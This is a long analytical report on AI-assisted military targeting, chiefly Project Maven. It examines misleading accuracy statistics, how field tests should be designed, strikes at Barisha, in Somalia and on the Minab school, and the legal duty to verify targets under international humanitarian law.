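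Claims about hit rates often describe how well drones track a chosen object. If operators send 100 drones at objects they have chosen and 80 hit, the hit rate is 80% even if only 65 struck military vehicles, while ten struck decoys and five struck civilian trucks. A better tracker would raise hits on all three kinds of object, so a higher hit rate is not evidence of better recognition unless someone also checks what the drones hit.

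Manson reports that US efforts to put automatic target recognition (ATR) on board drones have not succeeded, partly because the software was hard to fit to different makers' aircraft and boats. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but spray on the lens of a drone boat occasionally made the software lose track of a vessel. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone's publication said that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The companies were describing their own products, and their statements are not evidence of how carefully an operator can check a target in the last seconds of a flight.

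### Why combat results mislead

Combat rarely provides a list of correct answers for checking the software, even though it seems the most realistic test. Nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many vehicles were in the area, and vehicles that the software missed enter the record only if someone finds them another way. Even when a weapon hits a vehicle, the evidence of what it hit may be the same drone video that led to the strike, in which a good decoy still looks like a tank.

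Field accuracy figures also come from selected cases. Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects as military vehicles and 600 of the labels are right. Analysts reject 350 of the 400 wrong labels and, by mistake, 50 of the right ones. Forces then attack the remaining 600 objects, of which 550, or 92%, are military vehicles. An official could truthfully describe this as a 92% success rate for AI-assisted targeting, although only 60% of the software's labels were right and the analysts' checks raised the figure to 92%.

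Software also changes quickly. During the first Maven deployment, the algorithms changed within days. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing with the 18th Airborne Corps. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The figures from 2021 and 2024 therefore describe older software, and current software may be much better. But a developer cannot claim that a new version has fixed an old failure without testing it in the conditions that caused the failure.

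Most people who quote field results have an interest in them. Companies want contracts, programme managers want budgets and armed forces want to impress opponents. High strike counts are especially easy to misread. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The explainer draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, the system's main contractor. Manson cautions that the number need not be due to AI. The figure also does not show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

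### The case for speed

The military argument for this software rests on the volume of images, so it holds even if the software is no more accurate than a person. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Maxar sells these images and may have a reason to overstate the figure, but most images would go unseen even if the true figure were much smaller.

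When analysts lack time to view every image, less accurate software can help them find far more vehicles than they would alone. If 1,000 military vehicles are spread evenly over a set of images, analysts who view a tenth of the images and recognise 84% of the vehicles they see will find 84. Software that searches every image and detects 60% of the vehicles would find 600, and analysts who confirm 84% of those would end up with 504. False alarms add to the analysts' work. At the 16% precision of the earlier example, they would have to check 3,750 flags, and the gain disappears if they lack the time.

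Some evidence from practice supports such gains. Whitworth said computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*). He also reported that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to attack from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025).

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Whitworth and CSIS have both repeated this comparison, but their statements are not independent evidence for it. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one exercise in June 2023, but the study deliberately leaves out operational details and does not define "performance".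 The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, while the exercises used simulations and practice targets, and networks and sensors improved over the twenty years between them.

Much of the saving may have little to do with recognition. Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, perfect recognition software would save at most 3% of the work, while bringing the data together on one screen could save most of the rest. The Pentagon's AI chief claimed in September 2026 that Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A small team may therefore work very fast even with mediocre recognition software.

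Some of the speed may also come from fewer checks. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that software had replaced people at three of the six points where they had taken part in the cycle leading to an attack, and had reduced them to supervisors at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision. Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a cell of 20 people did this working in parallel, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. GZERO Media (2026) reports that after the system gained language models, it went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that, according to Manson, the ability to cross-check them is eroding.

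In an Air Force experiment on planning, a different task from vehicle recognition, AI produced more plans faster, but an officer told Breaking Defense that they contained subtle errors, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Such errors take more expertise to catch than obvious ones, so checking for them takes up more of the time the software was supposed to save.

### What a sound field test would report

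A good test compares the software's results with an independent record of which vehicles were present and where. On a training range, testers can put satellite-navigation trackers on every vehicle, so they also know about the ones that nobody found. The range should include civilian trucks, decoys and long stretches of empty ground. Testers can then report missed vehicles, false alarms per square kilometre and a confusion matrix, and calculate the precision for the mix of traffic expected in a real operation.

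A unit going to Norway needs to know how accurate the software is in snow, which an overall average does not show. The report should therefore give separate results for each sensor, distance, angle and type of weather. It should also name the software version and state whether the task was detection, recognition or identification. For each condition, it should list confidence scores beside the accuracy, because comparing them would reveal the kind of failure that Simpson described. Liezenga and colleagues did part of this by naming the military vehicles in the STORE images and separating the scores by viewpoint and object size.

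The test should also compare soldiers alone, software alone and soldiers with software, on the same images and with the same time limit. It should record speed, how often the soldiers corrected the software, and how often the software led them to a wrong answer. DOT&E recommends carefully designed surveys of operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which are hard to measure any other way.

The number of independent cases matters more than the number of frames. A score of 60% on 100 separate vehicles has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and on 20 vehicles about 21. Rare errors need much larger samples. If the software mislabels civilian trucks as military at a rate p, the chance of seeing no such error among n independent trucks is

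P(no errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with an error rate of 3% still has about a 5% chance of classifying 100 trucks without an error. A perfect result on 100 trucks therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out rates above one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trucks without an error.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing of AI has become difficult. Nobody could repeat a trial with 3,000 trucks every 90 days. A practical compromise would be to keep a varied set of recordings that developers never see, score every new version on it, and hold a full trial whenever the sensor, the region or the list of targets changes.

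## Strikes in which recognition or targeting software played a part

Few public records of real strikes name the software used, and fewer describe its output. Three cases are documented in enough detail to examine: a van near Barisha in Syria in 2019, US strikes in Somalia between 2015 and 2019, and a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. All three involve Project Maven, but that name covered very different software at different times.

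### From marks on video to lists of targets

Much of what is public about Maven's early years comes from Manson's book. The project's budget is secret, and for years reporters have been unable to get project documents through freedom-of-information requests. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, notes that Manson conducted hundreds of interviews but may sometimes have been given a curated view.

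Before Project Maven began, a colleague of Drew Cukor paid a start-up $120,000 to train a network on unclassified drone videos. The network put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted software in real use by the end of the year. The team met that deadline in Somalia, with software that marked objects in drone video.

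In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google, one of its suppliers, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Google's algorithms still stayed in use until early 2020, when Apple bought the company that had taken over their maintenance.

At first the marks appeared in each unit's existing video program. Palantir's prototype for a common display became Maven Smart System, which the 18th Airborne Corps began testing for targeting in 2020. The "points of interest" that the corps passed to Ukrainian forces in 2022 often included a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer described accepting the software's output in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System in 2025.

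In Somalia and at Barisha, "Maven" refers to software that marks people and vehicles in video, which can fail by mislabelling an object. At Minab, it refers to a platform that combines records from many sources and helps staff draw up target lists. This platform can also fail because someone entered a wrong description in a database years earlier.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a US helicopter attacked three men driving home from work at an olive press. Airwars names the dead as two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. Their friend Barakat Barakat lost an arm and can use only two fingers of his other hand.

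Manson's book first made Maven's part in this public in 2026. As Shabibi retells it, most US surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

The US military accepts that it hit the van but denies that the men were civilians. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that the military first claimed the helicopters had come under fire from the van and later acknowledged that this was untrue. In 2020 a spokesman told the US broadcaster NPR that a helicopter had fired warning shots and that the van had accelerated towards it. He said the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands, which US forces took as a sign of "hostile intent". The men never fired, and the military found no evidence that they were armed.

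NPR later sued for the military's 14-page internal assessment. The assessment attributes explosions after the hit to weapons in the van, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that there was no evidence of weapons. Fuel in a burning vehicle can also explode. According to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, whose author works for Airwars, the warning shots came only seconds before the strike. The driver would therefore have had little time to work out who was shooting and what they wanted.

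The assessment also gave less weight to photographs of the burnt van because they lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. WhatsApp and Facebook remove metadata automatically. Airwars found no requirement for metadata in 93 earlier requests for information from the military, or apparently in 1,300 earlier assessments. The military concluded that it had harmed no civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

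If Manson's account is right, the recognition software worked. It reported a vehicle, and there was one. But this tells a commander nothing about the people inside, as the rule for updating odds shows:

odds of fighters after the mark = odds before × P(mark | fighters) / P(mark | civilians).

A vehicle detector is as likely to mark a van full of farm workers as a van full of fighters, so its mark doesn't change the odds that a van carries fighters. If one vehicle in twenty on a road carries fighters, a marked vehicle still has a one-in-twenty chance of carrying them.

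The driver's behaviour could change the odds, but perhaps not by much. Suppose 60% of fighters and 30% of frightened civilians would speed up after warning shots. The odds that the people inside are fighters would then double from 1:19 to 2:19, which still leaves about a 90% chance that they are civilians.

Better detection can lead to more mistaken attacks if judgement does not improve with it. Suppose ten civilian vehicles pass near a raid, and people wrongly judge one in five of the vehicles they notice to be hostile. If they notice five, they will attack one. If software brings all ten to their attention, they will attack two, even though the software has made no false detections.

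The claim that the men would have survived without Maven is an inference. The van was close to the compound and, according to the military, heading towards a helicopter, so someone might have noticed it moments later.

People also misjudge who is in a vehicle when they find it by eye. A US strike on a truck near El Buur, Somalia, killed a woman and a child on 1 April 2018. The Pentagon acknowledged both deaths in its investigation, which The Intercept published and the Pulitzer Center (2023) summarised. This case is not evidence about Maven.

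### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The counts come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. The figures in the table are taken from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of The Intercept's article. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

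| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

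The higher rate is weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous. A single strike can kill many people, so one or two could account for all 19 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is less affected by such strikes, but a rise from one in seven to one in five among so few strikes could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear rise would not show that Maven caused it, because the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors.

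Looser rules could have produced Airwars' figures even if the software had no effect. Suppose the old rules would have allowed 64 of the 153 later strikes, and one in seven of these harmed civilians, as before. Suppose the other 89 were riskier strikes that only the new rules allowed, and one in four of these harmed civilians. About 31 of the 153 strikes, or just over one in five, would then have harmed civilians.

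It is also unclear how many of the later strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The software's first users in Somalia soon disconnected it, so some strikes in the second period may have taken place while it was off. According to Kraus, more than half its detections were wrong even after they resumed using it.

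The death counts are in dispute. In February 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, the woman and child near El Buur. But according to internal documents reported by The Intercept (2020), in the first half of 2019 alone the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The War Horse, a news site about the military, later gave the official total as four, adding a father and his 20-day-old child killed in February 2019.

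All four of those deaths occurred in the two years after Maven arrived, so the official count rose from zero to four, while Airwars' count rose from 25 to 79. Airwars uses local news, photographs and social media as well as official statements, which means its totals also depend on how well local people can report what happened. If reporting improved over the four years, that would account for part of the increase.

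The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they do not show that it increased harm either. Maven is meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the number of strikes, and therefore to the deaths, without making any single strike more dangerous. Deaths per strike would not capture that effect. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", a general claim that cannot be tested with these records.

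### The school at Minab

The strike on Minab hit a fixed site that was already in US military records. The case therefore concerns targeting software and the information in it, rather than software that recognises vehicles.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Livingstone gave a higher total of at least 168 in March, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175. Turse also reported a preliminary US finding that a "targeting error" caused the strike.

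The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International, which Livingstone cites, found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

The most detailed account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, based on people familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of Intelligence and Technology"), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, summarises it (Калинин, 2026). US military intelligence had listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility for years and never updated the entry, although nearly ten years of satellite images showed the new walls and separate entrances. One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main database,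 which planners used to choose targets.

Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data, then included the school among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays this part of Bloomberg's account and adds that some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Some had expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. This resembles the automation bias in the laboratory experiments, except that here people relied on the system for a check it may never have made.

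Staff cuts had removed people who might have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm reduction teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of the team reviewed the school before the strike. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours and ten people about 17. Planners can prepare such targets well before a war, so a larger team might have had time to review them all. To catch the mistake, it would still have needed access to the 2019 note or a reason to look closely at the images.

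### The dispute over the software's role

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not the result of an inquiry. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

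These statements are compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on a recommendation based on an outdated record. It is harder to tell whether the same strike would have happened without Maven. The wrong entry was older than the war, and staff compiling a list by hand from the same database could also have chosen the school. But Maven had cut the time needed to list proposed targets from hours to minutes, which left staff fewer chances to look at a particular site and ask when anyone had last checked it. If staff also believed that the software was checking for them, they had less reason to do it themselves.

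The evidence for the database error is stronger than the evidence for the software's influence. Satellite images show the wall, and the preliminary US finding also points to an error in targeting. Accounts of what staff expected from Maven come from unnamed people involved in the inquiry, who may want to shift blame towards the software or away from themselves. The inquiry's findings could settle some of this, but Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publishing them until after the US midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date.

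According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

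These changes address the faults that Bloomberg described, but they have two limits. The software can compare only the records it receives, so it could miss a note in an unconnected system, just as the planners missed the 2019 note. It also cannot correct the military's main databases, so a flagged entry stays wrong until a person corrects it, and other users may rely on it in the meantime.

An automatic check can also encourage the trust that contributed to the problem. Suppose it catches 80% of outdated entries, and staff used to catch half of them by hand. If staff keep checking at the same rate, only 10% of outdated entries get through, provided that the two checks fail independently. If staff stop checking because the software does it, 20% get through. That is less than the 50% that got through when staff checked alone, but twice as many as with both checks. The command could measure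 this effect by planting known outdated entries in training exercises and counting how many reach the final list.

### Harm that software might have prevented

Supporters of recognition software argue that it can also save civilians. This is plausible, because software that detects a person or vehicle everyone else missed can give a commander a reason to hold fire. At Barisha, the same detection might have served as a warning that people were driving past the raid.

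Kraus's examples from Manson's book concern what software would have done if people had used it. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike in which Maven played no part killed the aid worker Zamarai Ahmadi and nine relatives, seven of them children. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. For this to be true, the software would have had to detect the children, not just recognise a vehicle, and the crew would have had to notice the detection in time and call off the strike.

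Another Maven team member, who had witnessed a US attack on friendly forces in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot", on the grounds that it could have recognised patterns that people missed. That is possible, but Kraus's account contains no sign that anyone ran such an algorithm on the sensor data from that day. The same person claimed that "[t]he machine can't be worse than a human", which the 2024 comparison of soldiers and Maven contradicts, at least for the recognition of objects.

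*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) makes a more systematic case that AI could reduce civilian harm, drawing on a review of how attacks came to harm civilians in thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one, a pilot mistakenly linked a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly forces, and attacked that place. Software that compared the intended location with the one the pilot was about to attack might have caught the mistake. The review shows where software could help, but it doesn't document harm that software prevented.

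A record of strikes cancelled after a software warning would be hard to compile from outside, because a cancelled strike may leave only a line in a classified log, without the bodies, wreckage and witnesses that a mistaken strike leaves. If software marks a possible child and the commander holds fire, someone still has to establish whether the mark was right. Armed forces could collect these cases as airlines collect near misses, and they have an obvious reason to publish them if the results are good.

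### What case reports can and cannot show

A case report can show that a particular failure is possible and where in the process it began. Bloomberg's account of Minab points to a correction in one system that never reached another, a fault that other armed forces can look for in their own databases. At Barisha, if the men were civilians, the failure came after a correct detection, so testing the detector would not have revealed it.

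These cases are not enough to estimate how often such failures happen. Reporters learn about strikes that killed people and left someone able to describe them, and Maven's reported role at Barisha took about seven years to become public. In a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. One disastrous strike among that many does not give an error rate, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the others hit the wrong target. If Maven supported nearly all of them, there are also few strikes without it to compare them with.

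In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped to find targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, but it does not know whether software played a part in that strike.

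When reporters asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports the exchange and adds that none of the hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm that Airwars has reviewed examined the technology used to choose the target. Even if AI helped find the car, the label may have been correct, and al-Rawi may have died because nobody saw him or because the blast reached further than expected.

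To separate these possibilities, investigators would need a log of each strike showing what the software marked, its confidence and version, what people had already seen, and what they checked before approving the attack. They could then tell a wrong label from a wrong conclusion about a correctly labelled vehicle. To find out whether software changes the risk to civilians, they would also need data on strikes with and without it under the same rules. If the difference were as large as the one in Somalia, between one strike in seven and one in five, they would need nearly 700 strikes of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, whereas Airwars had 64 and 153.

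## Legal analysis of the duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on the people who plan and order attacks. It has no special rules for advice that comes from software. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which covers wars between states. Four of its duties matter most for recognising vehicles:

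| Duty | Articles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52(2) | Attack only military objectives: objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time |
| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use |
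| Precautions | 57 | Take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if the target proves not to be military |
| Weapons review | 36 | Determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, still applies to them. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify as customary rules that bind the United States. Customary law also governs most US strikes in Somalia and Syria, because the protocol does not cover wars against armed groups.

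The other two duties are less settled in customary law. The Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that custom included a presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. States disagree over whether custom requires weapons reviews, but the United States conducts them under its own policy.

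### Whether a score can settle doubt

A network may identify a vehicle beside a village road as a T-72 with 92% confidence, but no treaty specifies what percentage is enough to remove doubt about whether a target is military. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that an object was in military use. A confidence score is part of that information, but it supports a reasonable belief only if tests on similar vehicles, including civilian ones, in similar conditions have shown that the network is well calibrated.

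A display meant to support a legal decision should show the total probability for all civilian classes, because even a well-calibrated score for one vehicle type does not directly show how likely the vehicle is to be civilian. Suppose a network gives one vehicle 60% for the T-72 tank, 38% for the older T-55 tank and 2% for a civilian truck, and gives another 92% for the T-72 and 8% for the truck. The second vehicle has the higher T-72 score but is four times as likely to be a civilian truck. A network trained only on military classes cannot calculate the civilian total.

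The presumption in Article 52(3) covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, so it applies directly to a pickup that may be carrying fighters. When nobody can tell whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor, the duty to verify in Article 57 is more relevant.

### What a correct label leaves open

A working enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, but a network could correctly label a T-72 that soldiers are not allowed to attack or have no reason to attack.

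A recognition system labels a tank "T-72" whether or not its crew is surrendering. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they do not fight or try to escape. The tank remains military equipment, and forces may destroy it once the crew is out of danger, but they may not fire on it while the crew stands beside it with raised hands.

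Designers could not solve this simply by training the network to recognise a sign of surrender. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon described Iraqi tanks that approached the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets reversed, then turned their guns forward when the fighting began. The Pentagon rejected the suggestion that this was a false surrender, because a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender.

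The tank may also be a wreck. Destroying a burnt-out hull usually offers no military advantage, though a damaged tank that the enemy could tow away and repair may still be a lawful target. In 2022 Kyiv displayed wrecked Russian vehicles in a city square, where civilians came to look at them. An attack there would have killed visitors even if a network had identified every vehicle correctly.

A captured tank may be in service with the attacker's own side. Hitting it would not breach the rule that protects civilians, but much the same check is needed to prevent either mistake. Some armoured carriers serve as ambulances, and Article 57 requires attackers to check for special protection as well as civilian status. A label such as "MT-LB", a Soviet-designed carrier, identifies the type of vehicle but not whether it is an ambulance. The image will not show a red cross painted on the far side, and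 a painted emblem may be barely visible in infrared.

Finally, a lawful target may have people around it. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An image chip cropped tightly around a tank leaves out most of what a commander needs to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

### When a second look is feasible

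When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Orenstein likewise ties the standard to the time and resources available. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor described the duty as high but not absolute. It added that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

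In one of the committee's cases, NATO pilots flying at high altitude near Djakovica in Kosovo mistook a refugee convoy for military traffic and killed about 70 people. The committee accepted that aircraft may fly above the reach of air defences, but held that commanders must still take practicable measures to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. By that reasoning, a commander with a second drone already overhead would need a good reason not to use it, though the law does not require an army to use sensors it doesn't have.

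The value of a second look can be estimated. Suppose that 92 of 100 vehicles reported as "T-72, 92%" are tanks. A second sensor confirms 90% of tanks and wrongly confirms 5% of other vehicles, and its errors are independent of the first network's:

| | Tanks | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor confirms | 82.8 | 0.4 |
| Second sensor disagrees | 9.2 | 7.6 |

Of the confirmed vehicles, 99.5% are tanks. When the sensors disagree, the chance that a vehicle is a tank falls to 55%, which leaves serious doubt. The check prevents nearly eight mistaken attacks, but it also prevents attacks on about nine tanks. It prevents fewer mistaken attacks if both sensors tend to fail on the same images.

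Whether it is acceptable to delay an attack for further checks depends on the situation. If a tank is parked and no one is in danger, the attacker risks only losing sight of it for a while. If it is about to fire on soldiers, they could be killed during ten minutes of checking, and a quick look through the camera already on the target may be all that is feasible.

### Minab as a test of the rules

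The school in Minab was easier to verify than a moving tank because a building stays in place. Orenstein argues that the school was a civilian object when the missiles hit it, so the strike violated the rule of distinction on its face, however confident the planners were. The US holds, however, that an attack complies with the rule if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, since commanders can act only on what they know at the time. Under that standard, the dispute is about whether the planners' belief was reasonable.

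Orenstein finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The record was years out of date, the site was fixed, and unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use. US targeting doctrine requires staff to validate target data instead of accepting inherited database entries. A failure to verify would be a separate violation even if everyone believed the school was a base. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) also concludes that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. An article in Lawfare applies the same reasoning to lists of protected sites, which armed forces must keep up to date.

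Military lawyers also take part in US targeting at each level of command. But Orenstein notes that a legal review based on the same outdated record would not have revealed the error. If several officers check a target against the same wrong entry, they will all approve it, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of how thoroughly the target was checked.

The duty of constant care continues after the first missile strikes. According to Orenstein, three missiles struck the compound, one more than in some other reports, and the second hit a prayer room where children had taken shelter. Orenstein wants the inquiry to establish whether staff knew the result of the first strike before the later ones, or had programmed all three without further human assessment.

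Orenstein suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have passed on the old classification "with a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify an existing failure without having created the faulty intelligence. Both pieces predate Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, which fits their description of the problem.

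A final verdict on the Minab strike calls for caution. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. Whether the planners' belief was reasonable depends on what they knew and how much time they had, and the inquiry that examined this is unpublished. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still weighing the available evidence in November.

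Article 58 of the protocol also requires the defender, as far as feasible, to keep civilians away from military objectives. The introduction to *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military facility. A defender's breach of Article 58 would not release the attacker from the duty to verify.

The case also shows why time pressure is a disputed excuse. Planners who list 1,000 sites for the first day of a war may have only minutes to check each one, but they chose that pace. "Feasible" checks could mean those possible at the attacker's preferred speed, in which case faster software reduces the duty to verify, or those the attacker could have made beforehand, in which case faster software makes no difference for a site that has been there for years. The second reading fits the protocol better because Article 57 covers planning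 as well as the final decision. The two readings differ much less for a tank that appears without warning.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

In a weapons review under Article 36, a state assesses in advance whether a weapon would be unlawful in its expected use. For recognition software, reviewers would need to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in the places where forces intend to use it, not just its average score on a familiar set of images.

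The article does not specify how much a system must change before it counts as new. This mattered little for artillery shells, but Maven's developers have worked in 90-day cycles and retrained its algorithms overnight for Ukraine. A full legal review after each change would be as impractical as a full field trial. A similar compromise could work, in which lawyers approve a defined use and repeat the review when the conditions of use or error rates change beyond a set limit.

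It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets needs a legal review. Article 36 covers any new "means or method of warfare", which is broader than weapons. A government could reasonably conclude that software which changes how its forces choose targets is a new method. Another could treat it as ordinary office software, because a person chooses the target and another system delivers the weapon.

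### American and British rules on human control

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was first issued in 2012 and whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve the development and deployment of certain weapons.

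The directive does not require a human in the loop. It permits, subject to review, autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. The Pentagon nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

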